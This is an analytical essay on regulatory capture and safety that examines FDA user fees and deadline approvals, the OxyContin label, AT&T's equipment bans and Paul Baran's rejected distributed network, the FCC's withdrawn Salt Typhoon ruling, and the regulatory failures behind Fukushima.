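In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines won approval abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Companies wanted faster decisions, and so did AIDS activists, who had protested outside the FDA's headquarters in 1988 because people were dying while drugs waited for approval. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and use the money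 to hire reviewers. In return, the FDA promised to decide on most applications by a deadline. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Company fees covered 7% of the cost of the drug-review program in the 1993 fiscal year. In 2025 they covered 77%, or $1.36 billion out of $1.76 billion, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. The law requires fees to add to public money, not replace it, but it sets a low minimum for public spending. The 2025 minimum was about $288 million, the amount the FDA spent on drug review in 1997, adjusted for inflation. The program has grown far beyond its 1997 size, and fees have paid for nearly all of the growth.

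This arrangement gives drug companies less power than fee funding gave the lenders supervised by the Office of Thrift Supervision, because a drug company cannot take its fees to another agency. The FDA also pools the fees and sets them each year to meet a total revenue target, so approving or refusing one drug hardly affects its budget. The industry has influence because the law authorizing the fees expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA and the companies negotiate new performance goals. Patient groups and academics can comment, but Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service. If lawmakers let the fees lapse, the FDA would lose about three-quarters of its drug-review money.

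The original bargain is hard to call capture. Companies got the deadlines they wanted, but patients wanted them too, and many gained from earlier access to useful drugs. The stronger criticism is that a deal negotiated with industry measures what industry cares about most, which is speed.

### Approvals just before the deadline

A reviewer who still has a safety question in the tenth month of a review can approve the drug, refuse it or miss the deadline. No law requires the FDA to approve a drug by the deadline, and a refusal also meets it. But a refusal needs a justification, and a missed deadline counts against the agency's performance goals, so some reviewers may approve drugs they would otherwise have studied for longer.

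Daniel Carpenter, who, with David Moss, set the strict standard for diagnosing capture, tested this idea with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. Their article *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. After the fee law took effect, approvals bunched up in the weeks before deadlines.

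| Later event | Odds for deadline approvals, relative to other approvals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer drops at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If 2% of other drugs were eventually withdrawn, odds 5.5 times as high would mean that about 10% of the deadline group were withdrawn. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the true effect could be much smaller.

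The FDA disputed the result at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the agency could not replicate the numbers and was sending the journal a detailed letter. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of the FDA's drug center, pointed out that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. The comparison group is therefore small and may include unusually easy cases that reviewers finished early.

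Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and be riskier, whatever the deadline. But if that explained the pattern, drugs approved soon after a deadline should have at least as many problems, since they presumably raised even harder questions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 paper by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before their deadlines. The link looks real, though its size is very uncertain.

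Even if deadlines let through some unsafe drugs, faster review may have done more good than harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Tomas Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the fee law's faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It put the losses at no more than about 56,000 years, based on drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. This misses harm from drugs that stayed on the market, as OxyContin did at the time. The study also compares the fee law with the old, underfunded system, not with fees and looser deadlines, which might have kept most of the gains with fewer of the losses.

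### One sentence on a label

OxyContin is a tablet that releases oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, over about 12 hours. The FDA approved it in December 1995. The label included a statement that delayed absorption, which the tablets provided, "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug" (how likely people are to abuse it).

Purdue Pharma, the manufacturer, had given the FDA no study showing that this was true of OxyContin. One of its officials, Dr. Reder, admitted this in testimony and said he believed someone at the FDA had added the phrase on their own initiative. Purdue Pharma (2017) cited this testimony in a statement and said it was consistent with the recollection of Curtis Wright, the FDA's medical reviewer for the drug. Reder also stressed that the sentence used the words "is believed" and did not present the claim as fact.

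FDA officials later told Congress that the agency had expected less abuse because a patient who took the tablet properly would absorb the drug slowly and feel no immediate rush. Officials also pointed to MS Contin, a slow-release morphine that Purdue had sold for many years without significant reports of abuse. But people who abused OxyContin could break the tablet, which released a 12-hour dose at once. MS Contin's record, like decades of good mortgage data, came from different conditions. Doctors had prescribed it mainly for cancer pain, whereas Purdue intended to sell OxyContin for much more common kinds of pain.

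Wright later became an executive at Purdue. In 2003 he testified that he still believed addiction to OxyContin was rare, according to ProMarket, which traced this belief through a set of medical guidelines to a short letter published in 1980. The letter reported cases of addiction among hospital patients, so it is weak evidence about people who take opioids at home for months. Cooling-off rules for staff are meant to delay moves like Wright's. His move to Purdue does not show that the prospect of a job affected the review, and prosecutors never charged him with a crime. If his belief was sincere, it would fit cultural capture at least as well as a bargain.

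Purdue put the sentence at the center of its marketing to doctors, as Marketplace's *How one sentence helped set off the opioid crisis* (2017) describes. Annual sales of OxyContin grew from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000, according to *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (2009) by the physician Art Van Zee. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to a felony, misbranding OxyContin with intent to defraud or mislead. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and the company and executives agreed to pay more than $600 million. According to the agreed statement of facts, some sales representatives told doctors the sentence meant OxyContin caused less euphoria and had less potential for addiction than fast-acting opioids. Some also told doctors that the drug could help "weed out" addicts.

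The label changed in July 2001. The new version, an exhibit in a later legal case (*Exhibit 1031 OxyContin Label 2001*, 2001), opens with a boxed warning that OxyContin has an abuse liability "similar to morphine". In a 2003 letter quoted by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the FDA warned Purdue that its journal advertisements left out the fatal risks listed in that box. In 2010 Purdue switched to a tablet that was harder to crush. The FDA later determined that the original version's benefits no longer outweighed its risks, and refused to accept generic copies of it.

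Purdue pleaded guilty to federal crimes again in 2020 as part of a settlement worth more than $8 billion. That case concerned its conduct from 2007 onward, including payments to encourage prescriptions, so it adds little to what is known about the original label.

### How much harm the sentence did

The right baseline for judging the label's sentence is a world in which the FDA approved OxyContin without it. OxyContin would still have been on sale, and doctors would still have known that the government classed oxycodone among the medicines with the highest potential for abuse. A salesperson could still have said that slow release made OxyContin safer, but would have had no official text to show a skeptical doctor. The FDA could also have objected more easily, because the label would not have supported the claim.

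With the sentence on the label, a salesperson only had to exaggerate something the government had approved. Doctors had good reason to assume that the FDA would not allow such a statement, even a cautious one, without evidence. Some probably prescribed the drug for milder pain, or watched their patients less closely, than they would have if the label had not mentioned the subject.

Nobody has measured how much of this harm occurred. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (2022), by Abby Alpert and colleagues, provides the best evidence on OxyContin's overall effect. It compares states that made doctors use special triplicate forms to prescribe drugs like OxyContin with most of the rest of the country. Purdue considered these forms an obstacle to sales, according to its internal documents. In the years after OxyContin's launch, its distribution was more than 50% lower in the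 triplicate states. Overdose death rates in those states started higher but then grew much more slowly than elsewhere, and the gap persisted for two decades.

This is strong evidence that OxyContin and its marketing caused many deaths. It cannot isolate the effect of the sentence on the label, because the label was the same in every state. If anything, the comparison shows how much depended on marketing and local rules. The drug remained successful after the sentence was removed in 2001, perhaps because doctors had already formed their habits or because the sentence mattered less than the sales campaign.

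The epidemic had other causes too. Medical groups had been urging doctors to treat pain more aggressively, and other companies also sold opioids. Heroin drove a later wave of deaths from about 2010, and illegally made fentanyl drove an even larger one from about 2013. In 2002 Purdue Pharma argued that the vast majority of the deaths in question involved several drugs, not oxycodone alone. Purdue had an interest in saying this, and a drug can contribute to a death without being the only cause, but the argument is a fair reason not to blame every overdose on one product. The sentence on the label probably made a harmful sales campaign more effective, but it did not cause the epidemic by itself.

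The evidence of capture is weaker than the evidence of false assurance. Purdue gained from the sentence and later hired the reviewer, but a Purdue official blamed the FDA for the sentence, and the agency had a mistaken scientific reason for believing it. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, an accuser would still have to show that Purdue sought the sentence and used its influence to get it.

### Drugs that never arrived

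The economist Sam Peltzman made the opposite charge against the FDA in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Since 1938, companies had been required to show that new drugs were safe. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress also required proof that new drugs worked. The number of new drugs introduced each year then fell from roughly 40 to about 16.

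Peltzman used the market's earlier behavior to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and blamed the law for the drop. Patients lost the benefits of the missing drugs, and the makers of existing drugs faced less competition and could charge more. He estimated that these losses far exceeded the money saved on useless drugs and that, on balance, the law cost consumers as much as a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

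The decline had begun before 1962, so the law may not have caused all of it. Peltzman also judged drugs largely by how well they sold over time, assuming that doctors and patients learn which ones work. By that measure, OxyContin would have looked like a great success in 2000. But the basic point still holds. Patients harmed by an approved drug can often identify the cause, while those who die for want of an unapproved one rarely can, so regulators hear much more about the first kind of mistake.

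A regulatory barrier could make a catastrophe more likely if it keeps out a safer product. A new painkiller with less risk of addiction would have to pass the same expensive tests as any other new drug, while the older opioids stayed on sale. A strict rule can therefore protect a dangerous existing product even if no company lobbied for it.

### Favoring established companies without capture

Under Stigler's approach, that protection would be a sign of capture. Carpenter offered another explanation in *Protection without Capture* (2004) and developed it in *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA. He argues that the agency's power depends on its reputation among doctors, scientists, patients and politicians. Approving a dangerous drug damages that reputation and is hard to undo, so the agency waits until it has learned enough about the drug. It needs less new information when it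 already knows the company well.

This can favor large companies even when every drug must meet the same standard. Suppose the agency approves a drug once it is 95% sure that the drug is safe. From experience, it starts out 90% sure that an established company's drug is safe, but only 70% sure about a newcomer's. Suppose also that a safe drug is three times as likely as an unsafe one to succeed in a trial. One success raises the agency's confidence in the established company's drug to 96%, which is enough for approval. Confidence in the newcomer's drug reaches only 88% after one success, so it needs a second to pass 95%.

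The extra trial is a real barrier and could bankrupt a small company, but the agency has not favored anyone. Carpenter's account also explains why the first drug for a disease may get a quicker decision than later ones. Patients with no treatment press hard for approval, and the pressure eases once they have something to take. The first company then benefits from its rivals' slower reviews.

Faster approval for large companies is therefore poor evidence of capture on its own. The drugs' safety records after approval are more informative. Drugs from established companies should turn out to be unsafe about as often as drugs from newcomers if the agency holds both to the same standard, and more often if it has lowered the standard for established companies. Griffin and Tang applied a similar test to credit ratings.

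### Fees and fast reviews in 2026

The FDA now has many ways to speed up a decision. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*, which covers 1980 to 2022, found that more than half of approved products used at least one expedited pathway or special designation. Since 1992, more than one in ten new approvals have relied on a surrogate endpoint, an early measure such as tumor shrinkage that researchers expect to predict a real benefit.

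In June 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, went much further and created vouchers for drugs that served "national priorities", which would be reviewed in only one to two months. Peter Stein, a former head of the agency's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to *DIA*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that critics also objected that political appointees oversaw the reviews and that companies that met President Trump's demands received preferential treatment. If the complaint about preferential treatment is accurate, the government was using quick approval to influence companies, which is close to the reverse of capture but could weaken safety reviews just as much.

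The program gave vouchers to 22 drugs, and the FDA approved about a dozen of them, some at least eight months sooner than usual. The program has awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May 2026. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency had quietly shelved it. A government spokesperson said the program was continuing, but Kuntz cites sources who say career scientists have taken back control of the timelines for the remaining drugs.

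The FDA has also negotiated its next fee agreement with the industry, for fiscal years 2028 to 2032. One change would directly address deadline pressure. If an inspection finds problems at a factory, the FDA could extend its deadline once, by three months, while the company responds, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). An outside assessor would also study how the agency could reduce missed deadlines and avoidable refusals. The biotechnology trade group BIO (2026) maintains that fees do not change any safety standard or force the agency to take shortcuts.

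Consumer and patient advocates were less comfortable with the agreement when the agency presented it to them in April. According to minutes published by the FDA (2026), some worried that the emphasis on speed could overshadow safety. They also complained that the agreement had no measures of public health outcomes, so nobody could tell from it whether the fees were leading to safer drugs. Independent researchers cannot attend the planned meetings between the agency and companies about the system that monitors drugs already on sale.

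More money alone would not solve the problem. The FDA ended fiscal year 2025 with $414 million in unspent fees, and in November 2026 it had more than 1,000 open jobs after a mass departure of staff the year before, according to Bilodeau's *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (2026). A deadline puts more pressure on a reviewer who is also covering for colleagues who left. The current fee law expires on September 30, 2027, and a senior FDA official does not expect the midterm election results to affect its renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

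## Telecoms: how a protected monopoly kept out rivals and a safer network

For much of the twentieth century, American telephone regulators let AT&T judge whether other companies' equipment was safe for the network, whereas the FDA's own scientists judge whether a new drug is safe. AT&T's Bell System ran the long-distance network and most local service, and the company could say that another company's equipment would harm the network and forbid customers to use it. In the 1960s AT&T also rejected a design for a network that could keep working after a nuclear attack. More recently the phone companies have wanted less regulation. In November 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, withdrew a security ruling that they had opposed.

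### "Harm to the network"

A regulated phone company files a tariff, a document that lists its prices and the conditions that bind its customers. AT&T's tariff barred any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and a customer who attached one could lose service. State regulation had the same effect. The Arizona Court of Appeals (1982) later wrote that the phone company there had had a monopoly on phones and other customer equipment, at rates that a state commission controlled. AT&T owned Western Electric, which made the equipment, so the ban protected its manufacturing business as well as its phone service.

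AT&T had some reason to be cautious, because a badly made device can put a dangerous voltage on the line or send a signal strong enough to disturb other people's calls. But the tariff also banned harmless devices, and AT&T could bar a device without testing it.

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece and kept people nearby from overhearing. Its maker complained to the FCC in 1948, but the FCC did not rule until December 1955, when it sided with AT&T. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that decision in *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States* (1956). The judges pointed out that a caller could get the same result with a cupped hand, and that neither method affected anyone outside the conversation. *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) calls 1956 an important turning point, but the tariff that AT&T filed in April 1957 still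 contained the general ban.

Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, began selling the Carterfone in 1959. It linked two-way radios to the phone network, so a worker on an oil rig could talk to someone at home. An operator placed an ordinary phone handset in the device's cradle, with no wire joining the two systems. AT&T sold nothing similar but threatened to cut off lines that used Carterfones, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. Carter sued under the antitrust laws, and the court sent the dispute to the FCC. In August 1967 an FCC hearing examiner ruled that nobody had proved the device caused any harm. The FCC went further in 1968 and declared AT&T's general ban on other companies' devices unlawful. AT&T could still keep out harmful devices, but it could no longer presume a device was harmful because another company had made it.

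### Technical standards instead of a ban

AT&T's next tariffs allowed outside equipment, but often only through a protective device that the phone company supplied. Customers still could not use their own equipment to dial or send other signals that controlled the network. A later FCC order records rivals' complaint that AT&T was again assuming in advance that outside equipment would cause harm. In *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968), the FCC nevertheless declined to block the new terms, with one commissioner dissenting.

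In 1975 the FCC adopted a registration system. Once a manufacturer showed that its equipment met published technical limits, customers could plug it into a standard jack without AT&T's protective device. The rules covered four harms: injury to phone workers, damage to the phone company's equipment, billing errors and worse service for other customers. State regulators challenged the FCC's authority in court and lost, and the system took full effect in the late 1970s.

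Customers connected millions of phones, modems and fax machines from other makers, and the widespread damage that AT&T had predicted did not appear. Some of its warnings may still have been right, because the technical limits may have kept bad equipment out. History of Computer Communications describes a 1974 dispute over an answering machine that ran on four batteries. The FCC assumed that four batteries could do no harm, but because of the manufacturer's design mistake, the machine could in some circumstances. The network therefore needed some protection, and a public standard could provide it without giving AT&T control over its competitors. Safety arguments for limiting who may build AI raise the same question of whether testing the product would be enough.

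### A network with no center

Paul Baran, an engineer, joined the RAND Corporation in 1959, when it worked almost exclusively for the US Air Force. He described his work there in *An Interview with Paul Baran* (O'Neill 1990). The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that a surprise attack would destroy its ability to respond, so both were tempted to fire at the first warning, even a false one. Baran reasoned that leaders could wait if they had a communications network that they knew would still carry their orders after an attack. He thought Americans would be safer still if the Soviet Union had such a network too, which was one reason RAND did not classify the main reports.

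AT&T's lines carried all US military telephone traffic. Baran later wrote that in RAND's simulations, an attack aimed only at American nuclear forces also knocked out long-distance calling. Most telephone equipment survived, but calls depended on a small number of switching centers.

Baran's design had no center. Each switching station, or node, was linked to several neighbors. The network would cut every message into 1,024-bit pieces, which Baran called "message blocks", and route each one separately to the destination. Nodes would identify the best routes from the traffic that passed through them, and switch to new ones when an attack destroyed the old. The British computer scientist Donald Davies later arrived at a similar idea independently and named it packet switching, the term still used today.

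The design needed only about three times the minimum number of links. Connecting 100 nodes takes at least 99 links, but in a network that sparse, one broken link cuts some nodes off from the rest. Baran found that with about 300 links, almost any surviving node could reach the largest group of survivors. If an attack has a 50% chance of cutting any one route, two nodes with a single route between them stay connected half the time, while two nodes with four separate routes stay connected about 94% of the time. As with the mortgage securities, this works only if the routes fail independently, and AT&T's routes shared the same few switching centers.

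Blocks might have to pass through many nodes, and the existing phone system could not handle that many. It carried analog signals, which pick up noise at every stage, and AT&T never sent a call through more than five switches. A digital signal consists of ones and zeros, so each node can reconstruct it cleanly before passing it on.

### Why nobody built it

The Air Force had the money for the network, and Baran wanted AT&T to build it. The company's senior engineers told him the design could not work. Digital specialists at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, understood it easily, but headquarters considered them impractical. AT&T also denied that its existing network was vulnerable and, according to Baran, kept the military from seeing the data it needed to check that claim. After one exasperating meeting, Jack Osterman, an AT&T official, told Baran that the idea was bound to fail, and that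 even if it succeeded, AT&T would never allow the "creation of a competitor to ourselves."

Osterman's remark suggests that AT&T was protecting its monopoly, but Baran also gave more ordinary reasons for the refusal. Anything AT&T added had to work with all its old equipment, so it preferred to replace parts one at a time. Its top managers did not understand what computers could do for communications, and many thought it absurd to redesign a system that provided the best telephone service in the world.

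The plan survived AT&T's opposition. RAND's *Recommendation to the Air Staff* (1965) formally urged the Air Force to proceed, and a review committee run by MITRE, a nonprofit that advised the military, agreed. Then the Defense Department's lawyers decided that a long-distance network belonged to the Defense Communications Agency, a new body that handled communications for all the armed services. Baran thought the agency had almost no digital expertise and would botch the job. Frank Elldridge, a Pentagon official and former RAND colleague who had strongly supported the design, agreed. In 1966 they concluded that the agency should not get the money, because a failed attempt would give critics proof that the idea was impossible.

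Most of this comes from Baran's memory of events 25 to 30 years earlier. He had reason to resent AT&T, so his account is more credible when he takes responsibility for the final decision. Wired magazine also blames roadblocks at AT&T and the Pentagon for the delay.

Military bureaucracy was therefore the immediate reason the network went unbuilt, but AT&T's monopoly had already delayed the project by years and left the Air Force with no other company to hire. Regulation contributed by protecting that monopoly. However, Baran does not mention in his account that the FCC considered his design or that AT&T lobbied it to keep the design out, so the evidence falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. Competition would not have guaranteed a safer network, since ordinary customers had little reason to pay for one that could survive a nuclear war, but it would have given the Air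 Force, which did have a reason, another company to hire.

No nuclear attack tested AT&T's network, so nobody can say how much danger the delay added. A few years later, the Defense Department's research agency built the ARPANET, a packet-switching network and forerunner of the internet, mainly to let researchers share computers. Larry Roberts, who led the project, told a meeting of its veterans that the RAND reports had influenced his choice of a fully distributed design.

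### What the monopoly provided

AT&T's defenders could point to a reliable network and to universal service, the goal of affordable telephones for everyone. Regulators let the company charge more for long-distance calls and some equipment, which helped keep basic local service cheap. A rival that sold only the profitable services could have undermined that subsidy. A company that owned the whole network, including the phones, also could not blame another company for a fault.

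The monopoly's steady income paid for Bell Labs, whose scientists invented the transistor in 1947. They also developed the digital transmission that Baran's design for a safer network relied on, but AT&T refused to build such a network.

An antitrust case gives some evidence of how much innovation the company was holding back. The government accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. The case ended in a 1956 consent decree, a settlement that left the company intact but required it to license all its existing patents without royalties. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) compared later inventions that built on those patents with ones that built on closely matched patents from other companies. They found that the decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In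 an earlier working paper, Watzinger and colleagues put the overall increase at 17% and found that it came mainly from young and small companies.

The most likely explanation is that a newcomer with free access to Bell's patents could sell a transistor radio but still could not attach a telephone to AT&T's network. The study measures inventions, not safety, but it suggests that AT&T's control of the network was discouraging new telephone technology when Baran made his proposal.

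### The Salt Typhoon ruling

News reports in September 2024 revealed that Salt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, had broken into American phone companies. It got into at least nine, including AT&T and Verizon, according to The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks*. The hackers obtained records of whom people called, when and from where, and in some cases intercepted calls and texts. Their targets included Donald Trump and JD Vance. This was espionage, not a catastrophe, but a hostile government with access to a phone network might also be able to disrupt it in a crisis.

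The FCC responded in January 2025, five days before Trump took office. A 1994 law requires carriers to let police tap calls with legal authority. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the FCC's action, reported in *FCC Initiates Rulemaking to Secure Government Wiretap System* (2025) that the hackers had gained access to the wiretap system. The FCC ruled that the law also required carriers to protect their networks from unlawful interception. It said they were unlikely to comply without basic steps such as changing default passwords and requiring more than a password to log in. It also proposed rules that would have required communications companies to write and carry out security plans.

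In February, three trade groups representing wireless, cable and broadband companies asked the FCC to rescind the ruling, and they sent more letters from July to October. In November the FCC voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposed rules, giving its reasons in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems from Cybersecurity Threats* (2025). The 1994 law covers interception within a carrier's "switching premises", and the majority said the ruling had stretched this to the whole network. They also found the requirements vague and too uniform for companies of different sizes. Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said officials had told him the ruling would discourage carriers from cooperating with the government. The carriers had meanwhile agreed to patch equipment faster, tighten access and share more information about threats.

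Commissioner Anna Gomez, who dissented, thought the law did give the FCC this authority. She called the carriers' commitments "handshake agreements without teeth" and argued that if voluntary cooperation were enough, the breach would not have happened. In its order, the FCC acknowledged that the hackers exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. According to The Record, Biden administration officials had said that basic precautions would have made the campaign much harder and costlier for China.

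The withdrawal looks like corrosive capture, since an industry asked its regulator to drop a rule and the regulator did. Much of the order's evidence that carriers had improved their security also came from a letter written for their trade groups. But Carr had dissented from the ruling in January, a month before the groups filed their petition, so the lobbying may not have changed his mind. The legal objections were also serious, though they explain the end of the ruling better than the end of the proposed rules. The majority said the FCC should have written rules after public comment, but then abandoned the proposal that could have led to them. It also declined Gomez's request for a new, bipartisan attempt.

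The withdrawal probably made little immediate difference to security, because the ruling had been in force for only ten months and the FCC doubted that it was enforceable. The larger loss was the chance of a binding standard. Without one, outsiders depend on the carriers to say whether they have fixed their networks.

In February 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell said that AT&T and Verizon had blocked the release of security assessments by the cybersecurity firm Mandiant, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). AT&T and Mandiant declined to comment. In the 1960s, Baran had made a similar complaint about AT&T's secrecy.

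The FCC has since imposed some of the same basic measures elsewhere. In June 2026 it required participants in the emergency alert systems to use strong passwords and firewalls and to install security patches promptly (SC Media, *FCC approves new cybersecurity rules for emergency alerts and undersea cables*, 2026). The commission had also cited its action against Chinese companies as part of its alternative to the ruling. In August a House investigation found that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment and network connections in the United States, and that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers (DiMolfetta, *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, 2026).

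Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill in September under which government and industry would write voluntary security practices within 18 months of its passage. Carriers could also seek certification from independent assessors (Starks, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Certification might reward careful companies, but it could create false assurance if carriers could shop for a lenient assessor, as bond issuers shopped for ratings.

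The US cybersecurity agency also kept a 2022 report from the public for four years. The report, written for the agency, found that attackers could readily compromise American phone networks from anywhere in the world (Gallagher (2026), in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). Senator Ron Wyden said that publishing it earlier would have given Congress time to require security standards and prevent the breach. That may be too optimistic, because the report identified weaknesses in an old system that phone networks use to exchange signals, and the hackers may not have got in that way. One former official told Gallagher that the hackers used the system for some early reconnaissance, but that official and another said they entered the networks by other means.

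## Nuclear power: Fukushima, Davis-Besse and the charge of overregulation

AT&T could stop the military from checking whether its network would survive an attack, but nuclear power companies have to show a regulator how their plants would survive an accident. Critics accuse nuclear regulators of being either too lenient or too strict. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster partly on a regulator that deferred to the industry. In the United States, many engineers and politicians say the regulator has been so strict that it has kept safer reactors off the market. One agency can have both faults if it hesitates to close existing plants but demands years of proof from anyone who wants to build a new kind of reactor.

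### Japan's regulator and its ministry

From 2001 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between promoting and regulating it. Some later joined the power companies. In January 2011, months after leaving the government, a former head of the ministry's energy agency became an adviser to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

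The ministry had sided with TEPCO even before NISA existed. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected a reactor at Fukushima Daiichi told the government that TEPCO was hiding damage there. Officials gave the engineer's name to TEPCO, and the public learned only two years later that the company had falsified inspection records.

### The tsunami warnings

TEPCO received its first permit for Fukushima Daiichi in 1966. It designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 meters, the height a wave from Chile had reached at a nearby port in 1960. Four of the six reactors stood about 10 meters above sea level, and their seawater pumps at 4 meters.

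| Year | Tsunami height at the plant | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | The 1960 wave from Chile |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | A method from Japan's civil engineering society |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | TEPCO's calculation from a government earthquake forecast |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The civil engineers' method with newer data |
| 2011 | About 13 m, with flooding up to about 15 m | The actual wave |

The 2008 figure was based on a forecast from July 2002, when a government panel of earthquake scientists warned that a large tsunami could start anywhere along the ocean trench off northeastern Japan and put the chance at about 20% within 30 years. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate what such a wave would do at Fukushima. According to an internal email that later emerged in court, TEPCO's representatives resisted for about 40 minutes, and NISA gave way.

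In 2006 a study group that included NISA and the power companies found that a wave higher than the site could cut off all of the plant's electricity. Two years later, during a safety review that NISA had ordered, TEPCO's engineers used the 2002 forecast to estimate a wave height of 15.7 meters. They took the result to Sakae Muto, a senior manager in the nuclear division, who decided in July 2008 to ask the civil engineering society to study whether the forecast was sound. The study would take years, and TEPCO built no defenses in the meantime. Managers later said they had regarded the figure as hypothetical.

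NISA had another chance in 2009, when a geologist on one of its expert panels asked why TEPCO was ignoring a huge tsunami in the year 869 that had left sand far inland. NISA accepted TEPCO's interim safety report the next month. TEPCO did not give NISA the 15.7-meter estimate until March 7, 2011.

Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the plant's outside power. The emergency generators started as planned, but about 50 minutes after the earthquake the tsunami flooded generators and electrical panels in the basements. Only one of the 13 generators kept supplying power. It was air-cooled and stood on higher ground, and it prevented meltdowns in the two reactors it could power. The others failed together because one event could disable them all, much like the mortgages in a AAA security. Three reactors melted down, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

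### What the inquiry meant by capture

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament held 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *a manmade accident*, it concluded that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO amounted to "regulatory capture". The commission meant that TEPCO understood the technology much better than NISA and used this advantage to get rules postponed or weakened. This required no bribes and is close to what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture.

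The commission found that TEPCO fought new safety rules through the power companies' trade association because it feared they would interrupt its operations and help residents who were suing to close its plants. In the early 1990s, regulators decided that plants did not have to prepare for a long loss of all power, and asked the companies to help write the justification. NISA also failed to pass on measures that the United States had adopted after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to keep reactors cool when normal systems failed. The commission thought these measures might have prevented the accident.

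Regulators and companies had promised the public that a severe accident could not happen, which made it awkward to prepare for one. A company that installed new equipment to deal with a meltdown would seem to admit that its plant had not been safe before. Regulators therefore left such measures to the companies' discretion from 1992. In 2006 NISA resisted plans to bring evacuation zones into line with international practice, partly because the change might alarm residents. Unusually, the regulator and the industry came to depend on this false assurance themselves.

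Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the inquiry, called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" in the National Diet of Japan's *official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). He also blamed Japanese habits of obedience and group loyalty, and wrote that other Japanese people might well have acted the same way in those jobs. This cultural explanation is weaker than the commission's own evidence. TEPCO had obvious financial reasons to delay, and people in other countries respond to such reasons too.

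### Would a stronger regulator have prevented it?

The inquiry meets most of Carpenter and Moss's standard. It shows what the industry wanted and how the industry pressed for it, and the policy clearly moved away from public safety. It is harder to show that a better regulator would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the government did not owe evacuees damages. The majority reasoned that if NISA had forced TEPCO to act on the 2008 estimate, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall against a wave from the southeast. The real wave was much larger and also came from the east, so it would have flooded the plant anyway. One of the four justices dissented, arguing that watertight rooms for the electrical equipment would also have been an obvious precaution.

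The dissent is more convincing, because a fairly modest precaution worked elsewhere. At the Tokai Daini plant, farther south, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 meters after the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate. The wave was about 5.4 meters high. Workers had not finished sealing the wall and one pump flooded, but the others kept two of three generators running. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but survived because its owner had built on higher ground decades earlier.

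NISA regulated those plants too, so it did not stop a company from being careful. But in one respect it was probably worse than having no regulator. Japanese courts usually deferred to official approvals when residents sued over safety, so NISA's approval weakened another check on TEPCO. Nobody can say whether, without that approval, a court would have closed Fukushima Daiichi or ordered safety improvements there.

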